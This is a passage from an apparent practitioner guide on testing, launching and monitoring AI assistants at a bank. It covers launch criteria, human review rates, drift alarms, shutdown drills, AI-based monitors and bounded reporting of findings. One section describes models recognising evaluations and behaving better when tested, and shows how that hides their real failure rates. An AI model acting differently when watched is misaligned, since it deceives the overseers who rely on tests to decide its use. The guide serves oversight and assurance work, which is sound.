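The bank should base each limit on the harm it can tolerate. Suppose the complaints team can find and correct about 1,000 bad answers a month. At the card assistant's usual volume, that means a limit of 0.5%. If the bank sets the limit only after a test has shown a rate of 0.7%, somebody will find a reason to accept 0.8%, and that reason may sound sensible. If the bank later needs to change a limit, it should record who changed it and why, and test the assistant against the new limit with fresh questions.

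*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds this order into a procedure for qualifying AI agents. The organisation first defines what counts as a successful case and sets a target success rate. It then uses one set of cases to find the cheapest arrangement of human review that reaches the target. Finally, it freezes that arrangement and tests it on a separate set of cases. If no arrangement reaches the target, the agent doesn't qualify. The procedure judges the agent and its reviewers together, which makes sense because customers receive their combined output.

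### Met, not met and unknown

Reviewers can then mark each criterion as met, not met or unknown. The table shows how this might look for the card assistant.

| Criterion | Limit | Blocks launch? | Result | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 95% upper confidence bound below 0.5% | Yes | 2 in 1,500 random questions | Met |
| Needless refusals | No more than 5% | No | 45 in the same 1,500 | Met |
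| Other customers' records | No attack reaches them | Yes | 1 of 200 attacks succeeded | Not met |
| Approval of refunds above $30 | Staff catch 90% of planted errors | Yes, for these refunds | Staff caught 31 of 50 | Not met |
| Shutdown | Night staff can switch the assistant off within five minutes | Yes | Nobody has rehearsed it | Unknown |

A bank that turned the four test results into percentages would get 99.9% for good answers, 97% for avoiding needless refusals, 99.5% for privacy and 62% for refund approvals. The average is 89.6%, which sounds like a pass. Privacy has the second-highest score, even though anyone who discovers the successful attack can repeat it on other customers. A blocking criterion prevents this mistake because high scores on other tests can't make up for failing it.

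Success rates also don't measure how bad the failures are. Suppose two agents each make 10 mistakes in 1,000 payments, so both succeed 99% of the time. The first agent's mistakes cost $30 each. The second makes nine mistakes that cost $30 each and one that costs $5,000. The average loss in the worst 1% of payments is $30 for the first agent and $527 for the second. Statisticians call this average the conditional value at risk, and Chatrath and colleagues' procedure lets an organisation set a limit on it alongside the success target.

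"Unknown" covers tests that nobody ran, tests of an older version, and inconclusive results. Five bad answers in 1,500, for example, could come from a true rate above or below 0.5%. If the bank counted the missing shutdown rehearsal as a full pass, the assistant's average would rise from 89.6% to 91.7%, and its owners would have gained by not testing. Each unknown also adds risk. If three unknown criteria each have a 10% chance of being failures, there is a 27% chance that at least one is.

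Counting "unknown" as "not met" would be safer, but the bank could no longer tell which requirements need a fix and which need only a test. An engineer has to fix the privacy failure, but the shutdown may already work, and the bank can find out by rehearsing it one evening.

### A readiness contract for agents that staff build themselves

Many firms now let staff without engineering training build their own AI agents. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes one such agent in the legal department of a large aerospace company. When asked, nobody could say how the company would find out if the agent stopped working correctly, or who would get the alert.

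Their July paper sorts the ways such agents fail into nine classes and gives a check for each. The examples in the middle column are about an imaginary agent that reads contracts.

| Failure class | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Model dependency | The supplier withdraws the model | Confirm that the model is available and see whether a change of model alters the results |
| Tool invocation | The calendar tool returns an error | Make a simple call and inspect what comes back |
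| Retrieval | The agent searches last year's contracts | Ask test questions and look at the sources it finds |
| Permission and credential | Its access to a folder expires | Confirm that each login and permission still works |
| Output contract | It leaves out the end date | Compare its output with the required fields and format |
| Workflow and scheduling | Its Monday run stops | Find the last successful run and who gets the alerts |
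| Semantic degradation | Its summaries start to miss exceptions | Run typical requests and compare the answers with what the task requires |
| Ownership | The person who built it changes jobs | Confirm that it has a current owner and someone to call |
| Governance | It is missing from the inventory | Check its entry, version history and retirement rules |

A "readiness contract" turns these checks into a short list of observable conditions. For an agent that extracts information from technical documents, Levy and Berger suggest five: its sources are reachable, typical searches return current and relevant material, its tools return the expected fields, its output has the required structure, and it has an owner and a route for reporting problems. The firm shouldn't treat an agent that fails any of these as fully ready, even if it gives many correct answers. The firm can repeat the checks on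 a schedule or after a change.

Levy and Berger also built a prototype auditor, a customised version of ChatGPT that reads a description of an agent and the available evidence, then separates confirmed findings from reproducible risks, unknowns and checks that don't apply. They gave it six scenarios and wrote down the right finding for each before running it. In four, the evidence confirmed a fault (a missing source document, a missing output field, a tool error or an agent with no owner), so the right decision was "not ready". In the fifth, nobody could verify how fresh the sources were, so readiness was unknown. In the sixth, the agent's settings were private, and the auditor had to list the evidence it would need without claiming to have verified the settings.

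The auditor's decisions matched the expected ones in all six scenarios. Setting the expected findings in advance was good practice, but Levy and Berger wrote both the scenarios and the answers, and they acknowledge that the test doesn't measure how many real faults the auditor would find or how many false alarms it would raise. None of the scenarios involved a healthy agent, so an auditor that could never declare an agent ready might have done as well. Six successes would be compatible with a failure rate of 39% even if the scenarios had been a random sample. The auditor also runs on a language model, so an update could change its judgements without anyone noticing. A stronger trial would include both healthy agents and failures reported by other organisations.

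### From the marks to a decision

A launch decision needs more options than yes and no.

| Outcome | When it fits | What it could mean for the card assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | The system meets every blocking criterion, and someone accepts the remaining risk | All customers get it, with the permissions that the validators tested |
| Launch with limits | The failures concern something the bank can remove | It answers questions and blocks cards, but staff handle refunds above $30 |
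| Pilot | The system meets the blocking criteria, but some questions need real use to answer | 2,000 customers get it for eight weeks, and staff check a sample of answers |
| Hold | A blocking criterion is not met or unknown, and the bank can probably put this right | Engineers close the route to other customers' records, and validators test again |
| Reject | The fault is too costly to fix, or a simpler tool would do | The bank keeps its old chatbot |

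Based on the marks above, the card assistant is on hold. The bank could launch it with limits, removing its permission for larger refunds, if engineers fix the privacy fault, new attacks fail, and the night staff successfully rehearse the shutdown. The bank would then have to check that removing the permission hadn't broken anything else.

When a system fails its review, its owners sometimes propose a pilot as a compromise. A pilot is reasonable for questions such as whether customers will understand the answers. It would be wrong to use a pilot to find out whether one customer can read another's records, because the people in the pilot would bear the harm. A pilot without an end date may also turn into a launch that nobody approved.

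Some risk will remain even if the assistant meets every criterion. Two bad answers in 1,500 are compatible with a rate of 0.42%, or about 840 bad answers a month, and someone has to accept that risk on the bank's behalf. The OCC's framework, as Morrison Foerster summarises it, suggests that a bank may identify accountable executives and give someone the authority to approve a system at important points in its life. One executive, rather than a committee, should sign a statement that gives the remaining risks in plain numbers and the date the acceptance expires, since each member of a committee can assume that another has read the test report. If the executive can also waive a blocking criterion, the bank should record each waiver and report it to the board, because frequent waivers would mean that the criterion no longer prevents launches.

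### What the usual signals are worth

People often argue for a launch by pointing to a few encouraging signs. Each sign supports some conclusion, but usually a narrower one than they want.

| Signal | What it supports | How it can mislead | A check that would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High benchmark score | The model can do tasks of that kind | The bank's questions, documents and tools are different | Test the whole system on the bank's own cases |
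| Clean adversarial test | These testers found no way through in the time they had | The testers may lack skill, or the model may recognise the test | Plant a known weakness and see whether they find it |
| Complete paperwork | Staff considered the listed risks and assigned the duties | The running system may differ from the documents | Pick ten statements and compare them with the settings and logs |
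| Quiet pilot | Nobody reported a serious problem | Few people may have used it, or nobody was looking | Count the uses and grade a random sample |
| Human in the loop | Somebody has a chance to stop a bad output | Reviewers miss errors | Plant realistic errors and count how many they catch |
| User satisfaction | People find the system pleasant or convenient | Users may not know which answers are wrong | Compare the ratings of right and wrong answers |

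Chatrath and colleagues' results show that a benchmark score may be a poor guide to how much human review a system needs to run safely. They tested 16 agent systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed them to review 29.6%. For a hospital with 10,000 cases a month and reviews of 10 minutes each, the difference would be 160 hours of work a month.

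Both models are now behind the best, and 76% would be far too low a target for many uses. The amount of review is also surprisingly high, since a reviewer who made no mistakes would need to check only about 12% of GPT-5.4's cases, picked at random, to raise the total to 76%. The higher figures presumably allow for reviewers' errors and uncertainty in the sample.

### When a model recognises a test

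An adversarial test that finds no failures may have missed some. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026, amended in September) acknowledges that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It adds that readers should weigh that absence together with the remaining failures, the limits of monitoring and the evidence that the model recognises evaluations.

Some recent models show signs of recognizing when they are being tested. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did so. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) reported more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, comments that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of evaluations, including when it did not mention them, so the visible signs may understate this awareness.

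The effect on a test result depends on how often the model recognises a test and how much its behaviour then changes. Let $a$ be the share of test cases that it recognises, $p_r$ its failure rate on those, and $p_u$ its failure rate on the rest. The test measures

$$p_{\text{test}} = a\,p_r + (1-a)\,p_u$$

Suppose the model recognises 80% of the test cases as tests and never fails on them, but fails on 5% of the others. The measured failure rate is then 1%. Real users seldom write like testers, so the failure rate in use could be close to 5%. A larger test wouldn't help, because it would only measure the 1% more precisely.

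A model that recognises a test may still behave as it normally would, particularly if the question is only about a card fee. Recognition is a more serious concern when the test is whether an agent obeys its limits. Validators can use realistic records and tools in the test cases, and compare the model's behaviour when its written reasoning mentions a test with its behaviour when it doesn't. This comparison would miss cases where the model recognises a test without mentioning it, which gives a bank more reason to launch with narrow permissions and grade live conversations too.

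### Pilots that few people use

NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes a ten-month study of more than 55,000 messages at NYU Langone Health, where clinicians who had a tool that drafted replies to patients used its drafts only about 20% of the time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found low use in other live pilots as well, and clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts.

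Low use makes a tool look safer in a pilot than it is. Suppose a bank's fee-letter tool produces 5,000 drafts, and one in 1,000 contains a serious fault. The chance of staff seeing no faulty drafts would be less than 1% if they used all 5,000, but 37% if they used only 1,000. Staff may also use the drafts for easy letters and write the hard ones themselves, so the bank should identify the unused drafts and grade some of them.

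### How often people catch errors

Human review is probably the safeguard organisations rely on most. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which depended primarily on human evaluation.

In *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, Biro and Ratwani describe a test in which 20 primary care physicians each reviewed 18 AI-written replies to patients. Four of the replies contained errors, such as outdated vaccination advice or a failure to recognise a dangerous complication of diabetes. The physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one caught all four. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 35% to 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited.

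The group of physicians was small, and they may have taken less care than usual because the patients were fictitious. But more than a fifth of the drafts contained an error. People tend to relax when a system is usually right, so they might catch an even smaller share of errors at the lower error rates a bank would tolerate. If 240 of the 12,000 fee letters in the earlier example were faulty and staff missed two-thirds of those, 160 would reach customers. A bank that had assumed a 90% catch rate would expect 24.

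How often human reviewers catch an error depends heavily on the kind of error. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check carbon emission figures against tables from company reports. The workers believed that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had planted the errors by hand to imitate those of language models. The workers corrected 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors they had to apply the task's rules to recognize.

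The workers weren't professionals, and trained bank staff would probably do better on their own bank's rules. But a similar gap could badly distort a test with planted errors. If all the planted errors are swapped digits, staff might catch 82% of them. But if 70% of the real errors concern rules, such as which customers qualify for a fee waiver, staff would catch only about 46% of the real errors. The bank should therefore report a separate rate for each kind of error.

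Beck and colleagues also found that workers let more wrong figures through when they had to enter the right figure for each one they rejected. They rejected fewer correct figures too, so their overall accuracy was no worse. For fee letters, a bank would usually prefer a few needless rejections to missed errors, so its approval screen shouldn't make rejecting a draft much more work than accepting it. A small bonus for the most accurate workers had no clear effect. People who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors.

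Reviewers can't be relied on to know when they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced code with hidden defects. They were often highly confident even when they missed the defects, partly because they ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed them. A better interface may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display of a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt surer of their decisions, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

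In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer caught more errors when it could check more of the source. The reviewer, a Claude model, checked financial drafts written by a smaller one and could look up a limited number of lines in the original accounts. It caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. In a separate test, 30% of drafts were faulty, and the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per draft when told that the rate was 3%. People may respond differently, but a bank that tells its approvers how reliable the drafts are should check whether they then look at fewer customer accounts.

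A reviewer also needs the power to act. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) cites work arguing that a clinician's presence isn't enough without the knowledge to judge the output, room to think, authority to decide and a real opportunity to intervene. With agents, that opportunity may have passed by the time the final output appears. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs can't reliably catch agents' errors and testing can't cover every sequence of actions, so people need to supervise agents while they work. Such supervision is sensible for a large payment, but someone who has to approve every minor step will soon stop reading the requests. The bank could ask for approval only before actions it can't easily reverse.

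Medical Economics reports that among the physicians who missed most of the errors, 95% found the drafts helpful, 90% trusted the AI and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Their answers are decent evidence that the tool felt useful, but poor evidence that it was safe. A bank can check whether its own customers' ratings reflect accuracy by grading a sample of rated answers. If correct answers average 4.5 stars out of five and wrong ones 4.4, customers can't tell them apart, and a high overall rating shouldn't count towards the accuracy criterion.

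## Reviewing a system after launch

The evidence behind a launch decision covers one version of a system and the questions people asked at the time. It becomes less useful as the system and its users change, so the bank has to keep collecting evidence for as long as the system runs.

### Why a launch review expires

The supplier may change the model after launch. Chauvin and colleagues detected likely changes in hosted models at an average rate of 0.86 per service per year. If changes come at random at that rate, a service has a 58% chance of changing at least once within a year. The rate ranged from zero across OpenAI's 19 services to 2.2 per service per year at the hosting company Fireworks, so a bank can't assume that its supplier is typical.

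Customers' questions change too. The assistant in the earlier sampling example failed on 0.69% of questions overall when 2% were difficult. If customers come to trust it and bring it more hard problems, and the difficult share rises to 6%, the overall failure rate rises to 1.07% even though the software has not changed. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on workshops and earlier literature, quotes a participant who called such changes in users' behaviour "interpretive drift".

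Documents also go out of date, and the assistant will keep quoting an old tariff until someone replaces it. Staff who read every draft letter in the first month may be approving them without reading them by the sixth. Certavixx Technologies, a Dubai vendor with a commercial interest in AI assurance, describes human oversight that still exists formally but has "degraded into routine approval" in its July 2026 *Response to Consultation*.

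Agents tend to gain tools, and a new tool can make an old one dangerous. Suppose the card assistant can already order replacement cards, and the bank then lets it change addresses. Each permission looks harmless alone, but a fraudster who gets into a customer's account could now have a replacement card sent to a different address.

Ordinary software alarms rarely catch changes in a generative AI system's answers, because they count technical errors such as failed requests, not fluent but wrong answers. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) gives an example from March 2023, when developers noticed that GPT-4 was following instructions differently. OpenAI had announced no update, and no monitoring alert went off. The paper estimates that teams take between a day and several weeks to detect such changes. It suggests monitoring the length of answers and their similarity to earlier ones, which can reveal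 a change but not whether the answers got worse.

### Changes that force a new review

The bank should decide before launch which changes will reopen the review. Certavixx argues that reviews at fixed dates are too slow when an update changes a system overnight, and needlessly frequent when a system is stable. The table lists Certavixx's review triggers, adapted to the card assistant.

| What changes | Example | Possible response |
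|---|---|---|
| Model or supplier | The supplier replaces the model | Run the acceptance tests on the new version |
| Purpose or customers | The bank opens the assistant to businesses | Reassess the risk tier and write new test questions |
| Tools or permissions | It may now change addresses | Try attacks that combine new and old permissions |
| Prompt, filters or routing | A new instruction asks for shorter answers | Test for missing exceptions |
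| Data or memory | It starts to remember earlier conversations | Try to reach other customers' records |
| Behaviour | Staff overrule it twice as often as last month | Grade the cases they overruled |
| Incident or near miss | Night staff fail to switch it off | Restrict its actions until a drill succeeds |
| Event at a shared supplier | Another bank reports a data leak | Search the bank's own logs for the same fault |

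As Certavixx notes, a trigger need not lead to a full review. Abraham and Bucknall propose matching the response to the change. A large shift in what the system can do or refuses to do would require full re-evaluation. A measurable drift in its answers to a fixed set of prompts would require new documentation, and a change to a component, such as a filter or a search tool, would require a logged disclosure. They designed this for suppliers, but a bank could apply it to its own systems. They also warn that suppliers might tune a system to the fixed prompts while its answers to other prompts drift.

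A change can trigger a review only if the bank learns of it. Abraham and Bucknall found that five of nine suppliers documented a model version that customers could hold fixed, and only two flagged safety-relevant changes in their release notes. Contracts can require notice, but a bank may also want to test for changes itself. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats this as a statistical test of the hypothesis that the model hasn't changed. The tester has to balance false alarms, missed changes and cost.

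Hourly checks need not be expensive. At the prices Chauvin and colleagues used, checking one service every hour for a year would cost 14 cents with their method and $332 with a method based on exam questions. False alarms are a bigger problem. An hourly test that wrongly reports a change 0.1% of the time would produce almost nine false alarms a year, compared with fewer than one real change. If the errors are independent, requiring a second positive result an hour later would remove nearly all the false alarms.

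When the bank knows about an update, it can retest before customers see the new version. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes automatic gates that block an update if it falls below set standards, until someone has reviewed it. *RADE* (2026) recommends two sets of test cases for each update, a fixed one that shows whether anything has broken and a fresh one that reflects new kinds of request. It also defines a simple measure of drift,

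$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

where $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome that version $t$ chooses for request $x$, such as answering, declining, passing the case to a person or authorising an action. $\mathcal{D}$ is the range of requests, which the fixed test set represents in practice.

If the outcome differs on 18 of 1,000 stored requests, $D$ is 1.8%. Validators should read those 18 cases, starting with any that the old version passed to staff and the new one handles alone. $D$ does not count cases where both versions answer but the fee changes from right to wrong, so validators also have to grade the content of the answers.

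Comparing each version only with the one before it can also hide gradual change. If each of ten updates alters the outcome on 1% of requests, none may seem material, but the latest version could differ from the approved one on up to 10% of requests. The bank should also compare each new version with the last one that validators fully reviewed.

### Logs, samples and complaints

A reviewer has to be able to reconstruct a decision from the logs. For a single refund, the customer's message may be in the chat software, the tariff in a document store, the model's response in the supplier's records and the payment in the bank's ledger. Rao and colleagues list such fragmented logging as a barrier to monitoring. Attaching one reference number to every step would solve much of the problem. The bank also has to keep the logs long enough, because if it deletes them after 30 days, it can't investigate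 a fee that a customer first notices on a quarterly statement. Since the logs contain personal data, the bank should limit who can read them.

Reviewers grade a random sample of live answers, using the same definition of failure as before launch. They should draw the sample from all conversations, including those that customers abandoned.

Complaints can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, but they are a poor measure of how common a fault is. Participants in NIST's workshops expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. Some users may also not know they can report a problem. A jump in complaints still deserves investigation.

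### A weekly alarm

Suppose the bank has another assistant that answers branch staff's questions about procedures. It gives 40,000 answers a week, and the bank accepts a failure rate of 1%. Each week, reviewers grade 400 random answers, so they expect four failures. An alarm at five or more would be useless, because it would sound in 37% of weeks with nothing wrong. If the bank sets the alarm at nine or more, the chance that it sounds in a given week is

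$$P(X \geq 9) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{8} \binom{400}{k} p^k (1-p)^{400-k}$$

where $p$ is the true failure rate. At 1%, the alarm sounds in about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year. If the true rate doubles to 2%, it sounds in about 41% of weeks, so the bank waits about two and a half weeks on average. By then, the assistant will have given around 1,000 more bad answers than the bank had accepted. There is also a 12% chance that the alarm will stay silent for four weeks.

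The table shows the effect of a lower threshold or a larger sample, assuming that each answer takes five minutes to grade.

| Answers graded a week | Alarm at | False alarms a year | Chance of catching a doubling each week | Average wait | Grading time a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 9 | 1.1 | 41% | 2.5 weeks | 33 hours |
| 400 | 8 | 2.6 | 55% | 1.8 weeks | 33 hours |
| 400 | 7 | 5.7 | 69% | 1.5 weeks | 33 hours |
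| 800 | 15 | 0.9 | 63% | 1.6 weeks | 67 hours |
| 1,600 | 25 | 1.1 | 91% | 1.1 weeks | 133 hours |

Lowering the threshold to eight looks worthwhile, since it saves most of a week and adds only one or two investigations a year. At seven, staff would investigate a false alarm about every two months and might stop taking alarms seriously. Larger samples are worth paying for when each extra week of failures does a lot of harm. Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC framework similarly suggests setting thresholds according to a system's potential consequences, autonomy, expected variability and rate of change.

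None of these settings is good at catching a small rise in the failure rate. If the rate goes from 1% to 1.25%, the original alarm sounds in only 7% of weeks, so reviewers would wait an average of 15 weeks for it. They should therefore add up the weekly results as well. Over a year they grade 20,800 answers, and 260 failures instead of the expected 208 would be unlikely to occur by chance.

The bank also needs a plan for responding to an alarm. A workshop participant told NIST that it is often unclear what to do after finding an anomaly. The plan could name the person who receives the alarm, set a deadline for finding the cause, and list the functions to restrict in the meantime.

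### Rare but severe failures

Weekly samples measure average performance. Suppose the procedures assistant tells staff, once in 20,000 answers, to release a payment that the bank must hold for a sanctions check. This happens about twice a week, and a sample of 400 answers misses both cases in 98% of weeks. After a year and about 100 such answers, there is a 35% chance that reviewers have seen none. Even if one appeared in the sample, it would add only one to the week's error count, so a single severe failure should set off an alarm.

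For the few failures that matter most, the bank can check every relevant case. If 200 answers a week concern held payments, a reviewer could read them all in about 17 hours. Software can match every payment an agent makes with the approval for that payment. Staff should also report near misses, such as a colleague stopping a payment just before it went out, because these are probably more common than losses.

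### Rehearsing a suspension

For more consequential or autonomous systems, Morrison Foerster's summary suggests that a bank may test how it detects and contains a failure, suspends the system, maintains essential services and recovers. In its response to the Financial Stability Board's (2026) request for comments on 12 practices, Certavixx counts an untested emergency stop among the weaknesses that good controls elsewhere can't offset. It also objects that none of the case studies accompanying the practices showed anyone using a kill switch, even in a test.

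A useful shutdown drill starts with a planted fault, since staff may take longer to notice a problem than to switch the system off. Suppose an observer introduces a fault into a test copy of the card assistant at 2:00 a.m. The night team notices it at 2:40, agrees to suspend the assistant at 2:50 and has it off by 2:52. A drill that began with an order to switch it off would have recorded two minutes instead of 52.

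The observer should also check what continues after the assistant stops. Refunds it has already approved may be queued to go out at 6:00. The team then has to find the customers affected, correct their accounts, and decide what evidence it needs before restarting the assistant. The bank should repeat the drill whenever the assistant gains a new tool, because engineers may have forgotten to connect the tool to the switch.

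### Can another AI system do the monitoring?

People grade only 1% of the procedures assistant's answers, but a second model could read all 40,000 and raise an alarm the same day. Certavixx argues that continuous assurance, based on a system's current state, could give banks and supervisors a better view than periodic reviews of documents. It adds that an agent's errors can spread through connected processes before people can intervene through a periodic review.

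The main objection, which Certavixx also raises, is that a monitor may share models, data or other dependencies with the system it checks. Suppose the assistant gives 400 bad answers a week and the monitor caught 80% of planted errors in a trial. The bank would expect the monitor to miss 80 a week. But if half of the 400 come from an outdated manual, and the monitor checks answers against the same manual, it will pass all 200. It will also miss about 40 of the rest, for a total of 240, three times what the bank expected. A shared model creates a similar problem, and one update could change both the assistant's answers and the monitor's standards on the same day.

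The bank can reduce the overlap by using another supplier's model for the monitor, keeping its version fixed, and giving it the current procedures directly from the department that writes them. Certavixx adds that the people responsible for the monitor should be separate from those who run the system. Models from different suppliers may still make some of the same mistakes because they are trained on much of the same text, so people should keep grading a random sample that includes answers the monitor passed.

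Automated monitoring also can't replace validation. A monitor compares results with thresholds but doesn't test whether those thresholds are still appropriate. It might show excellent accuracy on card procedures while branch staff have started asking the assistant for advice on loans. Certavixx recommends continuous monitoring, a new validation after a trigger, and periodic independent reviews. The periodic reviews are still needed because triggers cover only the changes that someone anticipated and noticed.

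### Auditing the monitoring

An auditor can test the monitoring by planting known errors and following them from the grading queue to the response. For the procedures assistant, the auditor might add 40 realistic bad answers to the queue without telling the reviewers, while ensuring that branch staff never see them. Some should come from an outdated manual, to test whether an automated monitor also misses such errors. The planted errors should push the week's count past nine, so the auditor can see whether the alarm reaches the right person and what that person does.

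If the reviewers flagged only 30 of the 40, they would measure a true failure rate of 2% as 1.5%, and the alarm would sound in about 15% of weeks instead of 41%. The average wait to detect a doubling of the failure rate would grow from two and a half weeks to more than six.

The auditor should also recount the failures for a past week from the original logs and check that the sample covered every channel, since a broken connection could leave out all the questions from one region. If someone raised the threshold from nine to 12 soon after an alarm, the auditor should ask why. If the assistant fails on 1% of answers, there is a 34% chance of a year without an alarm but only a 4% chance of three such years in a row. After three years without an alarm, the auditor should therefore find out whether the assistant is better than the bank assumed or the alarm has stopped working.

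## Reporting findings without overstating assurance

A careful review can still mislead a board if the reviewer, or someone passing on the results, describes them too favorably. Reviewers can reduce this risk by writing findings that readers can check and stating the limits of each conclusion alongside it.

### Writing a finding

Suppose validators report that "human oversight of refunds needs strengthening". The card assistant's owner could email staff a reminder to be careful, and nobody could show that the reminder wasn't enough. Auditors usually avoid this problem by dividing a finding into five parts. The table applies them to the failed refund test from the launch review, with some invented details.

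| Part | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | What should happen? | Staff should catch at least 90% of planted errors in refunds above $30 |
| Condition | What did the reviewer observe? | From 5 to 16 October, eight approvers caught 31 of 50 |
| Cause | Why is there a gap? | The approval screen doesn't show the tariff. When validators added it, the same staff caught 27 of 30 new errors |
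| Effect | What harm could follow? | If 5% of the 300 refunds a month are wrong, staff would miss about six, worth $340 in all |
| Recommendation | What should change? | Add the tariff to the screen, and stop the assistant proposing these refunds until staff pass a new test with 100 planted errors |

The cause matters most in choosing the repair. If the validators had blamed carelessness, the bank might have paid for training and left the screen as it was. The effect is smaller than the original wording suggested, and the reviewer should say so. A fraudster who learned to trigger wrong refunds could make it larger, and the finding should state this as a separate risk instead of referring vaguely to "significant losses".

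American bank examiners use a similar format. The OCC's *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a manual for examiners, requires "Five Cs" in a formal finding: concern, cause, consequence, corrective action and commitment. Each finding may cover only one concern, and examiners must avoid vague or overbroad language. The commitment records who will fix the problem and by when. Examiners must also name the people responsible for the problem whenever possible. This makes it harder for a department to shift responsibility onto a committee, but it may discourage staff from reporting their own mistakes.

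### Forms of conclusion

An outside auditor also has to reach a conclusion on the bank's whole claim, such as the earlier one that fewer than 0.5% of the assistant's answers about card fees from January to June contained an error that affected what the customer would pay.

| What the auditor found | Conclusion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Enough evidence that the claim is right in all material respects | Unqualified | Two errors in 1,500 random answers, with complete logs |
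| A material problem confined to part of the claim | Qualified: the claim is right "except for" that part | The bank lost the logs for March |
| A material error that undermines the whole claim | Adverse: the claim is wrong | Thirty errors in 1,500, spread over every month and type of fee |
| Too little evidence, and the gap could affect the whole claim | Disclaimer: the auditor gives no conclusion | The bank kept only the conversations that customers rated |

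These terms can confuse readers outside the profession. A qualified opinion contains a reservation, which readers may miss because "qualified" usually means competent in everyday English. A disclaimer means that the auditor couldn't tell whether the claim was true, but it looks like legal small print. A board that asks only whether the auditor found errors could mistake a disclaimer for good news.

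An unqualified opinion also doesn't mean that the assistant is good. If the bank had claimed only that fewer than 10% of answers were wrong, an assistant that got 8% wrong could have received one. Readers therefore need to see the claim as well as the opinion.

The wording also depends on the level of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor might write, "In our opinion, fewer than 0.5% of the answers contained a material error." For limited assurance, the usual form is negative, as in "Based on the work described, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the rate was 0.5% or higher." An auditor who did very little work could truthfully write the second sentence. If the true error rate were 1%, someone who graded only 100 answers would have a 37% chance of finding no errors. The report therefore has to summarize the work next to the conclusion, where people will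 read it.

### Replacing "audited and safe"

Suppose the bank fixes the assistant's privacy fault, rehearses the shutdown and takes away its power to propose refunds above $30. The project manager then announces that "the assistant was audited and is safe". But validators tested it, which isn't an audit, and "safe" has no pass mark. A bounded statement might read:

> In November 2026, the bank's independent validators tested version 3.2 of the card assistant, running on the supplier's model of 1 October. The tests covered answering personal customers' questions about cards and fees, blocking cards, and refunding fees up to $30. The assistant gave two bad answers to 1,500 questions drawn at random from call-centre records. At 95% confidence, the failure rate is below 0.42%, or fewer than about 840 bad answers a month. None of 200 attacks reached another customer's records, and night staff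 switched the assistant off in four minutes. The validators did not test conversations longer than five messages or chats opened by a customer's own AI agent. These results apply only while staff handle refunds above $30. They expire on 31 May 2027, or earlier if the bank changes the model, prompt, data sources, tools or permissions.

All the tests have to cover version 3.2. If the engineers had fixed the privacy fault after the 1,500 questions, the statement would combine results from two different systems.

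A board member may have only a minute for this item. The short version can leave out how the validators chose the questions, but it has to keep any limit that could change the decision:

> **We recommend launching the card assistant with refunds above $30 disabled**, because staff checking those refunds missed 19 of 50 planted errors. The test results are consistent with up to 840 bad answers a month, and the complaints team can correct about 1,000. None of our 200 attacks reached other customers' records, but a more skilful attacker might succeed. Nobody has tested long conversations, which account for about one question in ten. After launch, staff will grade 100 answers from these conversations each week. This advice expires on 31 May 2027, or earlier if the system changes, and the board must decide whether to accept these risks until then.

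The long conversations stay in the main text because they could change the report's conclusion. If the assistant failed on 5% of those 20,000 questions, the long conversations alone would produce 1,000 bad answers a month, enough to take up all of the complaints team's time. They could go in an appendix if they made up only one question in a thousand.

### How claims grow as people repeat them

People who pass on a result usually shorten it, and the limits are the easiest part to cut. For example, a validator might write that none of 200 attacks reached other customers' records. The project manager then writes "no privacy failures" on a slide, and someone else writes an advertisement promising that customers' data "cannot leak". Each writer may believe that the new wording means the same as the old.

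People can similarly misreport a test as an approval. The staff newsletter reports that the validators "approved" the assistant, when they only tested it and an executive accepted the remaining risk. This confusion can leave the bank without a real decision if the executive signs because the validators seem to have approved the assistant, while the validators assume that the executive weighed the risks. People can also overstate reports on controls. An auditor may confirm that staff approved every large refund for six months, and a salesperson may then describe the refunds as "independently verified", although nobody checked whether the amounts were right.

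Colour ratings can hide missing evidence. Suppose a bank tracks 20 criteria and has tested ten, of which nine passed and one failed. If each criterion stays green until someone reports a problem, the board sees 19 green ratings and one red. If untested criteria were grey, the board would see nine green, one red and ten grey. Amber for missing evidence is only slightly better than green, because readers will probably take it to mean a minor fault.

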